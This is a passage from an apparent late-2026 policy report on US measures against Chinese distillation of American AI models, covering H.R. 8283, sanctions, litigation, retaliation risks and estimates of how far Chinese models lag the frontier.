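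### The April memorandum and H.R. 8283

On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent federal agencies NSTM-4, a memorandum on distillation. The memorandum blamed organisations "principally based in China" for industrial-scale distillation campaigns, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026). Michael Kratsios, who heads the office, promised to share information with American companies and help them coordinate and develop good defences. His only promise on penalties was to "explore a range of measures". *AI Distillation Attacks*, from IAPS, a think tank that wants a stronger response, says the memorandum needs specific penalties and a policy on the link between distillation and access to chips.

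A House bill goes further. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), numbered H.R. 8283, defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities in order to build or improve another model. The copier must also do at least one of three things:

- get round access controls, identity checks or regional restrictions
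- use false or unauthorised credentials
- break terms of use that forbid training other models on the answers

The last condition requires no deception. Under the bill, a company that opens an account in its own name and pays its bills still carries out an attack if it breaks the terms of service by training a model on the answers. AI companies write those terms, so they would partly decide what counts as a threat to national security. The bill covers foreign companies from any country, so a start-up in Paris could be put on the same list as Moonshot, while an American start-up that did the same thing could not.

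Officials could infer a customer's purpose from the volume and pattern of its requests, its use of several accounts, or a match between its requests and the development of another model. Such inferences would make the law easier to enforce but could put honest researchers under suspicion. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill's aim but wants it changed to avoid discouraging legitimate research.

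The timetable limits what the bill would do about past campaigns. The government would have 180 days to identify who carried out attacks and who ran the networks of false accounts, and it would publish a list of recent attackers. By day 210, BIS and its partner agencies would have to vote on adding offenders to the Entity List, but only for attacks after the assessment ended. If the assessment took the full 180 days, that vote would cover about a month of conduct. None of the roughly 190 million exchanges in Anthropic's September report would require a vote. The president could still freeze past attackers' assets, but would not have to.

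This forward-looking approach makes some sense as a deterrent. A company has a reason to stop if it can still avoid punishment by doing so, but not if it expects to be punished for last year's campaign whatever it does next.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on 22 April, a week after its introduction. In June its sponsor, Bill Huizenga, offered it as an amendment to a larger bill. This version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), gives the Commerce Department the leading role that the original gave the State Department. Khawam thought the annual defence bill might be another way to pass it. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). But in mid-November *The Case for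 Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging the government to pass H.R. 8283 and to put the Chinese developers on the Entity List.

### Entity listing and sanctions

BIS can add a company to the Entity List without a new law. Khawam would start by adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, with a presumption of denial for license applications. The House Select Committee on the CCP asks for much the same. The three developers would then lose their chance to buy the H200, though other Chinese companies can still get approval to buy it.

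A listing has large gaps. It does not by itself stop a company from renting chips abroad, and Chinese companies have set up new subsidiaries within weeks of being listed. BIS has suspended the rule that would cover such subsidiaries.

If listing does not work, Khawam proposes using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president declare a national emergency and restrict dealings with foreigners. An order could bar American cloud companies from renting the listed developers computing power for training. It could also freeze the American assets of individual executives, engineers and resellers who ran a campaign, while leaving their companies free to trade.

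His last step is full blocking sanctions, which would bar Americans from almost all dealings with the company and with any entity in which it owns a stake of half or more. The government could extend the sanctions to foreign cloud companies that kept serving it, so they would have to choose between one Chinese customer and the American market.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened unspecified sanctions on 21 July, five days after the release of Kimi K3. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, quotes him as saying that officials were finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones. Such a watermark, a recognisable pattern in a model's text, could show that a Chinese model was trained on American models' answers, but not whether the developer bought them through false accounts or collected them from public web pages.

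Sanctions would also burden American companies. Khawam expects cloud companies to face a lot of extra screening, and firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models to face hard questions. An American company running Kimi K3 on its own machines sends nothing to Moonshot, but it might still need a lawyer to tell it whether it could keep using the model. Khawam recommends general licences and grace periods for such cases.

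### Going to court

American companies could also sue, or prosecutors could bring charges. According to Sokhansanj, most of the obvious laws are poorly suited to distillation cases. Copyright protects human authors, so an AI company does not own its model's answers in the way a novelist owns a book. Patents protect methods, and someone can distill a model without using the methods behind it. A trade secret must be secret, but anyone with an account can see the model's ordinary answers.

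Sokhansanj wrote in July that the trade secret argument would be different if copiers could obtain hidden reasoning traces, but that there was no evidence of this. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that Chinese developers had obtained such traces. The companies deliberately hide the traces and do not sell them, so a trade secret claim over them would be stronger than one over ordinary answers. A court would still have to decide whether a company has kept something secret if users can extract it from the model with a clever question.

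The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, is more promising. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court interpreted the law to depend on whether a person may enter part of a computer system, not on why they enter it. A customer who breaks the terms of use therefore probably is not hacking. But a company that returns under a false name after a ban gets past a barrier. Sokhansanj compares this to *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who entered others' details to extract records from a public website.

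The House committee wants Congress to widen the law by defining this kind of distillation as a controlled transfer of technology. It also wants suitable cases referred to prosecutors under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Economic Espionage Act. The Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when someone takes files. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer who had stolen more than 1,000 files while secretly running a Chinese start-up. Distilling a model doesn't require taking files, so the same charge would be harder to prove.

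Winning in court might not achieve much either. Prosecutors are unlikely to get custody of a defendant who stays in China, and a plaintiff can collect damages only from property that American courts can reach. Charges could still make it risky for an engineer to attend a conference abroad.

### What Moonshot could lose

The measures differ greatly in what they would cost a company such as Moonshot:

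| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main cost to Moonshot |
|---|---|---|
| April memorandum | In effect, without penalties | Better-informed American defences |
| H.R. 8283 | Approved in committee; still awaiting passage in mid-November | A place on a public list, and possibly the penalties below |
| Entity List | BIS can use it now | American chips and other technology that it could otherwise buy under licence |
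| Cloud ban under IEEPA | Khawam's proposal | Training power from American cloud companies |
| Full blocking sanctions | Bessent threatened sanctions in July | American customers and payments, and foreign partners that fear sanctions themselves |
| Lawsuits and charges | Available, with little precedent | Property within reach of American courts, and safe travel for staff |

Losing computing power would probably hurt Moonshot most. The Business Times reports that the company usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Being named on a public list would hurt much less, although it might worry foreign investors and customers.

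To deter a company, however, a penalty must depend on what the company does. It has a reason to stop if:

(p₁ − p₂) × L > G

Here p₁ is the chance of punishment if the company carries on, p₂ the chance if it stops, L the loss from punishment and G the gain from carrying on. Suppose, with invented figures, that copying is worth $50 million to a company and sanctions would cost it $1 billion. If carrying on means a 20 percent risk of sanctions and stopping removes that risk, stopping saves the company an expected $200 million, more than the copying is worth, so it should stop. But if the company would still face a 17 percent risk of the same sanctions for other reasons after stopping, it would save only $30 million, less than the copying is worth, so it should carry on.

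Moonshot may now have less incentive to stop distilling American models. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July a White House official accused the company of distilling them and of using banned Nvidia chips. The November rule then restricted large rentals of computing power for every company headquartered in China, whether or not it had copied an American model. Washington has therefore begun to take away the computing power Moonshot most needs without offering to restore it in return for better behaviour. It could restore some of the incentive by granting rental licences to companies that stop, but that would supply the computing power that the chip controls are meant to withhold.

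Once a company is on the Entity List, the US can no longer deter it by threatening to list it. BIS had already listed Zhipu in January 2025, for helping to modernise China's military, when Anthropic accused it of a distillation campaign in the summer of 2026. This doesn't prove that listing fails to deter distillation, because distillation was not the reason for the listing.

### Would anyone believe the threat?

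Khawam argues that sanctions should be optional so that a president can offer to withhold them in return for better behaviour. A law that required them automatically would remove that bargaining power.

A threatened penalty is also less credible if the government is free to withhold it. In 2025 Washington blocked sales of the H20 and then allowed them, and it suspended its rule on subsidiaries as part of a trade truce. A Chinese executive could reasonably expect Washington to trade away a penalty for distillation too. Khawam acknowledges that past American responses to Chinese theft of intellectual property have often been disappointing. The November rule shows that Washington will sometimes act, but that rule concerned chips, where Washington already had years of practice.

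The promise to stop must also be believable. Khawam would lift pressure in return for "verifiable commitments", but Moonshot would find it hard to prove that it no longer bought American models' answers through resellers. American companies could check whether known patterns of requests had disappeared, but they would see much the same thing if Moonshot had only hidden its requests better.

Charles Sun doubts that penalties address the right problem. In *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (2026), Sun argues that Chinese subsidies reward developers for acquiring capabilities, and that American law cannot change those subsidies. In March 2025, Shenzhen gave about 40 companies vouchers for computing power worth nearly 200 million yuan. A development zone in Beijing refunds 40 percent of computing costs on domestic chips and 30 percent on others. When foreign chips become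 scarce, companies depend more on this support and so have more reason to pursue the state's goals by any available means, including distillation.

This is a good reason to expect Chinese developers to keep trying if they lose access to American models, but it is a weaker objection to penalties for fraud. A subsidy may increase demand for better models, but a developer can meet it by hiring experts to write examples or running more reinforcement learning. A penalty only has to make false accounts less attractive than those alternatives. Sun accepts that prosecutions can deter particular acts and does not recommend giving them up.

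### Punishing fraud instead of distillation

Ryan Fedasiuk, who co-wrote the report on Chinese chipmaking machines, proposes a narrower offence than H.R. 8283 does. He argues that the United States should be ready to sanction Chinese developers for industrial-scale fraud, but not for distillation itself.

His main practical reason is that nobody could enforce a ban on distillation. Any customer can save a model's answers and later rearrange them into training data, and from outside this looks like ordinary use. He cites the Lawfare article in support, though Sokhansanj's argument there is a little different. Sokhansanj argues that the law should target false identities and evasion of access limits, because treating answers as property would give AI companies control over text they did not write.

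Fedasiuk also thinks a ban would damage American AI. Every developer distils, and if frontier companies sold only models that nobody could learn from, that would protect two or three of them and hurt everyone else. He credits DeepSeek's R1 mainly to a change in reinforcement learning and thinks that ending the Chinese campaigns would slow China's progress without halting it.

His line is easier to apply than the one in the House bill. To prove fraud, an investigator needs evidence of who opened the accounts and how they hid their identity. The investigator doesn't need to prove that the company then trained a model on the answers, or how much that model improved, though both affect how serious the case is. The Paris start-up that used its own name would face at most a claim for breach of contract.

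Fedasiuk's proposal would leave some copying unpunished. A Chinese developer could still buy saved conversations from a broker, use a foreign subsidiary that an American company had knowingly accepted, or train on an open-weight model. But the proposal would make large, fast campaigns through false accounts riskier to run, and these are the most useful for copying a new closed model soon after its release.

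### Is it fair?

American AI companies trained their own models on other people's work, much of it without permission. When Anthropic published its accusations in February, Elon Musk called the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale", according to Khawam. It seems inconsistent for these companies to object when someone learns from their models' answers.

Khawam replies that scraping web pages differs from running tens of thousands of false accounts to get around a ban, and that authors can sue American companies in American courts. In July a court approved a $1.5 billion copyright settlement by Anthropic, which lends some support to the second point. Anthropic could not expect as much from suing Moonshot. Khawam also argues that the government has its own interest in keeping advanced skills out of China's military, whatever the AI companies have done. That is true, but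 it justifies penalties only to the extent that distillation transfers those skills.

These replies support a rule against fraud much better than a rule against breaking an AI company's terms of use. The second rule would let companies that learned freely from everyone else use the state to stop others from learning from them.

Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, objects to those terms altogether. Asked what the government should do about Chinese distillation, he said "I would do nothing", according to Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026). He wants small American developers to be free to distil frontier models too, so that people have good open-weight models that are not Chinese. He thinks AI companies overreach when they dictate what customers may do with a model's answers, and he sees the worst outcome as a single company controlling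 the most powerful AI.

Frontier companies need to earn back the cost of training, which is harder if anyone may copy their models cheaply. Tan accepts this and wants them to keep charging enough to stay in business, a balance he calls "a tightrope". His plan would also give Chinese developers another way around restrictions on American AI services. If an American start-up distilled Claude into an open-weight model, Moonshot could download it and learn Claude's skills from it without opening an account. Americans would get the same benefit, so this doesn't make the plan wrong, but it would weaken any attempt to keep such skills from China.

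Tan and Fedasiuk disagree less than they seem to. Tan wants developers to "come in the front door" and does not defend stolen credentials. A government could allow open distillation by paying customers and still punish those who lie about who they are.

### Would China retaliate?

China objected as soon as the White House issued its memorandum. PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* quotes a Chinese official who urged the United States to "stop suppressing China's technological development". Martindale reports that in September Beijing warned of countermeasures if Washington tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

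Beijing has acted on such warnings before. In June, after the United States added companies to a list of Chinese firms with military ties, China put ten American companies on its export control list, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026). Chinese exporters may no longer sell them goods with both civilian and military uses. The ten include defence contractors and drone makers, as well as MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, two companies trying to reduce American dependence on Chinese minerals.

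Minerals are China's strongest means of retaliation. OpenAI and Anthropic have few sales in China to lose, but American manufacturers need heavy rare earths, and Khawam cites CSIS's finding that the United States has no significant capacity to separate them. Retaliation could therefore hurt other industries, even though the penalty mainly protects AI companies.

Khawam proposes moving in steps, tying each one to documented conduct, saying in advance how a company can get the penalty lifted, and preparing for retaliation at every stage. China's response in June partly supports his approach, because China answered one list with another and did not cut off minerals to American industry in general. But it was responding to a list that mostly affects Pentagon purchasing. Imposing blocking sanctions on one of China's leading AI companies would provoke China much more, so a small first step, such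 as sanctions on a few resellers, would let Washington learn more about the risk while risking a less severe response.

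## Whether the controls have slowed Chinese AI

American companies and their allies lose money and goodwill because of controls and penalties. These measures can be worthwhile only if they leave Chinese AI further behind than it would otherwise be. Analysts usually express the gap between Chinese and American AI in months. Estimates from the second half of 2026 range from about two to seven months because they use different tests and compare different models.

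### How to calculate a lag

To calculate a lag, an analyst takes a Chinese model's score, finds the first American model that scored at least as well, and counts the time between the two releases:

lag = release date of the Chinese model − release date of the first American model to match it

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many tests into one score. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scores 153.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, scores 150.0. Kimi K2.6 therefore lags Gemini 3 Pro by 153 days, or five months. If it had scored 1.6 points lower, GPT-5 would have matched it and the lag would have been 256 days. Epoch AI's error range for Kimi K2.6 is 148.4 to 159.3, so chance alone could move the lag by several months. Some of that error probably affects all models alike,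 which would make the comparison more reliable than the range suggests.

The lag also grows between releases. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, although neither model had changed.

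How far behind a model appears depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* compared open-weight and closed models on 17 benchmarks and found that the open-weight models were four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on those with secret ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, sometimes by accident when the questions turn up in its training data. Keeping the questions secret makes such tuning harder, but it also makes the tests harder for outsiders to check.

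Another method estimates the lag from the length of the tasks that models can complete. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) applies it to data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The best closed models could complete tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight models could, and that length was doubling every 5.5 months for closed models. A ratio of 1.74 is about 0.8 of a doubling, so the open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind.

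Unreleased models can change the answer too, because developers often use a new model internally for some time before they sell it:

real lag = measured lag + a − c

Here a is the number of months the American developer kept its model private, and c is the same figure for the Chinese developer. If the measured lag is three months, a is four and c is one, the real lag is 3 + 4 − 1 = 6 months. Raschka counts only publicly available models, which excludes restricted ones such as Anthropic's Mythos, and acknowledges that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

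These estimates all compare open-weight models with closed ones, not China with the United States. They are still a fair guide to China's position because leading Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max is closed, but it scored 150.2 in Epoch AI's data from May, slightly below the open-weight Kimi K2.6.

### The latest estimates

The best Chinese models are about three or four months behind in general ability. The newest figure is Raschka's, at 93 days. Mozilla published an estimate of 4.4 months in September, and Epoch AI found an average of four months from January to May.

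Chinese models are further behind in cybersecurity, the skill that led to the June order against Anthropic. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, matched the scores that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found a slightly smaller lag in July. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the earlier GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models from four months before on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. In a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence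 because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also warns that the lag may change, because in April two closed models made some of the largest jumps it had ever seen, and Chinese developers had not yet shown that they could match them.

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then tested Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results. On the same 32-step network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 partly caught up with the best closed models in overall score on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn 41 recent flaws in a browser component into working attacks. It scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for the best earlier open-weight model. But K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack, and the one that matters most to defenders, in which the attacker can run any program on the victim's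 machine. The best closed models managed it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

### How the gap has moved since 2023

In mid-2023 the leading open-weight models were American. SemiAnalysis calls Meta's Llama-2-70B the first open model to approach the frontier. Chinese models were far behind. On the index that SCSP uses, the best Chinese model scored 26 points below the best American model in September 2023. DeepSeek closed most of that gap by early 2025.

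The table shows each model's lag on its release date. The figures come from Raschka and from *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a different Artificial Analysis index.

| Date | Model | Lag at release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B (American) | 2.3 months | Raschka |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek V3 | 9.8 months | *How far behind is open-source AI?* |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | 4.3 months | Raschka |
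| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.2 months | *How far behind is open-source AI?* |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months | *How far behind is open-source AI?* |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 3.1 months | Raschka |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.1 months | Raschka |

In cybersecurity, AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for models from January to September 2025, and of four to seven months in July 2026. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag in general ability rose slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four months in May 2026.

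The lag has fallen on the main Artificial Analysis index, but extending that trend gives an unreliable forecast. In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, drew a trend line through the lags on that index and found that it would reach zero around 3 December. Dborin didn't trust the forecast, because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed just under five months for the whole period, and much of the improvement on the main index came from programming. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on a related index.

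Chinese developers narrowed the gap quickly until early 2025 and have since stayed a few months behind. Supporters of the controls could argue that the chip shortage kept Chinese developers from closing the rest of the gap. But a follower who learns from the leader's releases may tend to stay a few months behind even without a shortage.

### Why a small gap does not show that the controls failed

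Measuring the effect of the controls would require comparing today's gap between American and Chinese AI developers with the gap that would exist without the controls, which nobody can observe. Without them, Chinese developers might have caught up by now, or they might be where they are today.

How far a company's models lag behind the frontier depends on more than its access to chips. Amazon has no trouble getting American chips, but on 3 December its Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the frontier, almost twice as far as the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Kimi's roughly three-month lag therefore isn't simply a measure of its developer's shortage of chips.

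The controls on computing power also had large gaps while developers were building the current Chinese models. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips in foreign data centres were crucial to developing Kimi K3. If so, K3 depended on rented American chips and is little evidence of what a Chinese company could do without them.

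Critics of the controls also have good evidence. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of its (more speculative) estimate for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only 1.8 points lower. Rented chips can't explain that result, because the estimate includes operations wherever they took place. Copied answers may explain part of it. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that analysts also credit the Chinese companies' efficiency. Whatever the causes, a final training run with a tenth of the compute was enough to come close to an existing model.

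If supporters attribute every Chinese success to smuggling, rentals and copying, no result could count as evidence against the controls. The new rule on rented chips and the stronger defences against distillation offer a fairer test. If both hold for a year or more and the best Chinese models are still only three months behind, it will be hard to argue that those models depended on American chips and the outputs of American models.

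### The delays to GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4

The first signs of such a test came on 26 November 2026, in a Reuters report carried by The Business Times and based on people familiar with Zhipu and Moonshot. Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, according to the report. Two people said it had missed that date, and one of them partly blamed American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Zhipu had then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the same person said the November rule on rented chips could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

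In the meantime, Zhipu released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, a quarter as many as GLM-5.5. Zhipu says a new design lets it perform like a model with two to three trillion. Zhipu has also switched on part of its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026).

Moonshot depends more on foreign computing power because it rents chips abroad to train its models. If it lost all its overseas computing power, the usual six months between its major releases could grow to a year or more, and Kimi K4 would come out around mid-2027 instead of early that year. Moonshot is trying to rent more chips in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

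One person told Reuters that the safeguards against distillation had already slowed Moonshot's work. After OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to copy, Moonshot began to distil models from Google and Meta, whose latest releases were attractive substitutes. Moonshot, Google and Meta did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that Moonshot recently cancelled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre. It also reports that DeepSeek researchers estimated internally in October that they were three to six months behind the best American models, and that the gap could grow to nine months if they lost all access to American models for distillation.

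Several of these effects are still only forecasts:

| Reported effect | Has it happened? | Cause or condition |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.5 misses its November date | Yes | Partly safeguards against distillation, according to one person |
| Moonshot's work slows, and it turns to Google's and Meta's models | Yes | Safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to one person |
| Moonshot cancels its Indonesian deal | Yes | No stated cause |
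| GLM-5.5 slips to early 2027 or later | Forecast | The rule on rented chips |
| Kimi K4 slips to about mid-2027 | Forecast | Moonshot loses all its overseas computing power |
| DeepSeek's lag grows to nine months | Forecast | DeepSeek loses all access to American models' answers |

As Cornelißen points out, all the information about the delays comes from insiders, who may know the schedules well and still have reasons to emphasize American measures. Blaming the controls is easier than admitting to a failed training run, and it may help a company ask Beijing for money or chips. GLM-5.5 is also four times the size of the model behind GLM-5.4, and such a large increase could cause delays by itself.

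The sources' account of the causes is consistent with the dates. They blamed the safeguards for GLM-5.5's delay, and the rule on rented chips only for possible future delays. The rule can hardly explain why GLM-5.5 was already late, because it took effect only a week before the story appeared and existing data centres have until February to get a licence. But one person's partial explanation is thin evidence of how much the safeguards achieved, and a delay of a few weeks is small.

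The forecast for Kimi K4 would matter much more. Kimi K3.1 Pro matches an American model from 1 September 2026, so China's lag would reach ten months if no Chinese developer released anything better before July 2027. That is unlikely, because Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba are also working on new models, and Moonshot may not lose all its foreign chips. A longer gap between Moonshot's releases could also matter less if Moonshot used the extra time to improve K4.

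### Do chip controls and service controls reinforce each other?

Two policies are complements if each achieves more when the other is in place, and substitutes if each makes the other less necessary. Suppose, with invented figures, that chip controls alone would delay a Chinese developer by two months and service controls alone by one month. The controls are complements if together they would cause a six-month delay, but substitutes if the combined delay would be only two months.

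Whether a Chinese developer can use answers from American models in place of chips depends on what it does with them. To teach a model a new skill, for example, it can buy worked examples from Claude or use its own chips to let the model find solutions by trial and error. When chips are scarce, the examples become more valuable. Blocking only one sends the developer to the other, so there is good reason to block both.

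For other work the developer needs both copied answers and chips, because it cannot train on the answers or serve customers without chips. In these cases a chip shortage already reduces what the developer can gain from copying, so service controls add less.

The DeepSeek estimate suggests that, at least for now, chip controls and controls on AI services make each other more effective at slowing training. DeepSeek's researchers, working with scarce chips, expected to lose three to six months if they could no longer distil American models. With plenty of chips, they could probably have shortened that delay by running longer reinforcement learning. This is an inference from one leaked estimate about one company, but it fits Nathan Lambert's description of distillation as a way to turn money into compute.

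Tightening either kind of control also gives developers more reason to evade the other. A developer that loses rented chips has more reason to open false accounts, and one that loses its accounts has more reason to look for smuggled chips. Demand can also shift between AI services. When OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to copy, at least part of the demand went to competitors, as Moonshot's move to Google and Meta shows. If Google and Meta add equally good safeguards, Moonshot will have fewer strong American models to copy, though it could still use open-weight ones.

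### Four policies and four meanings of "stop"

"Stopping" China can mean halting its progress, delaying it, keeping a fixed gap or limiting how widely China can run good models. The likely result of each policy differs from one aim to the next:

| Policy | Halt progress | Delay it | Keep a fixed gap | Limit wide use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither control | No | No | Only if American developers stay faster | No |
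| Chip controls only | No | Yes, but copying shortens the delay | Possibly, if officials keep updating the rules | Yes, the strongest effect |
| Service controls only | No | Slightly, mostly for new skills | Unlikely | Hardly at all |
| Both | No | Yes, the longest delay | The best chance, though not a secure one | Yes, little more than with chip controls alone |

No combination of controls on chips and AI services halts China's AI progress, because China makes some of its own chips, its researchers keep finding more efficient methods, and it has open-weight models that nobody can take back.

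With service controls alone, a Chinese developer could buy as many Nvidia chips as it could afford. It would lose American models' answers as a cheap source of training data, but it could hire experts to write examples and give its own models much more practice. It might need extra time to learn a skill that an American company had just introduced. American companies would also lose their advantage in computing power, which is harder for China to replace than the answers.

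Chip controls are most effective at limiting how widely AI is used, because running a model takes computing power no matter who trained it. But more efficient models make up for some of the chip shortage. AISI compared Claude Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro on tasks that both solved reliably. At the developers' advertised prices, it calculated a cost of $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for V4-Pro. Prices reflect profit margins and discounts, so they don't measure compute directly. But if a Chinese model needs a tenth of the compute that an American model needs per task, China can complete as many tasks with a tenth of the chips.

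Chip and service controls together look most useful for delaying China or keeping it behind. Chinese developers would take longer to gain a new AI skill if they could neither copy it quickly nor run many experiments to rediscover it. Controlling hardware alone leaves private companies to prevent the copying. Their defences may already have delayed GLM-5.5 without any new law, so the case for adding service controls doesn't necessarily mean the government should impose them.

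### Is a delay of months worth its cost?

Chatham House expects controls on chips alone to "largely fail", even at slowing China down. It points to smuggling and better algorithms, and also argues that countries benefit from AI by getting it into widespread use, often through small models for particular jobs, which a lead of a few months in the best model does little to prevent. But small models also take chips once millions of people use them, so the point about widespread use partly supports chip controls. Chatham House wants to keep the controls and combine them with limits on access to finished models.

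*Beyond Chips*, from the Washington think tank American Action Forum, reaches a milder conclusion, advising policymakers to use export controls to slow China rather than to stop it. It cites the Cold War, when the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc through a joint committee. Those controls delayed the bloc's access to technology but did not prevent it. The paper also notes that under export controls, American companies have to pay for compliance and may lose foreign customers to competitors from countries with looser rules.

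AISI's work on cybersecurity shows how a delay can help defenders. When a closed model becomes able to find and exploit a new kind of flaw, defenders with access to it can start repairing their systems before an open-weight model gives everyone the same ability without safeguards. Extra delay helps only if they make those repairs. Suppose a hospital needs five months for repairs, and the open-weight model arrives four months after the closed one. The hospital is exposed for one month, and two more months of delay would prevent that. A hospital that needs a year would still be exposed, but for six months instead of eight.

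The same reasoning applies to military uses and economic competition, but the benefit is harder to see there. A lead of a few months matters a good deal if AI is about to speed up its own development, as Dario Amodei and others expect, because the lead could then grow quickly. It matters much less if armies and companies take years to put new models to use. It isn't yet clear which will happen, but there are already costs, since companies began to delay and cancel AI cloud business within weeks of the November rule.

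A longer lag could also give American developers room to slow down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, an essay published on 1 December, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue for "pacing", a deliberate slowdown that would leave more time for work on safety and security. They want American companies to do this even without an agreement with China. Such a plan depends on how quickly China would catch up if the United States slowed down, which today's lag doesn't measure.

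Tilmanr and Schaeffer divide the abilities of Chinese models into those that China develops with its own chips, talent and data, and those that it takes from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation and other means. If most were homegrown, Chinese developers could keep their present speed during an American pause and catch up in about three months. If many came from American models, a pause would slow Chinese developers too, because they would have fewer new abilities to copy. They focus on distillation because it may contribute a lot to Chinese models and seems easier to stop than the other routes.
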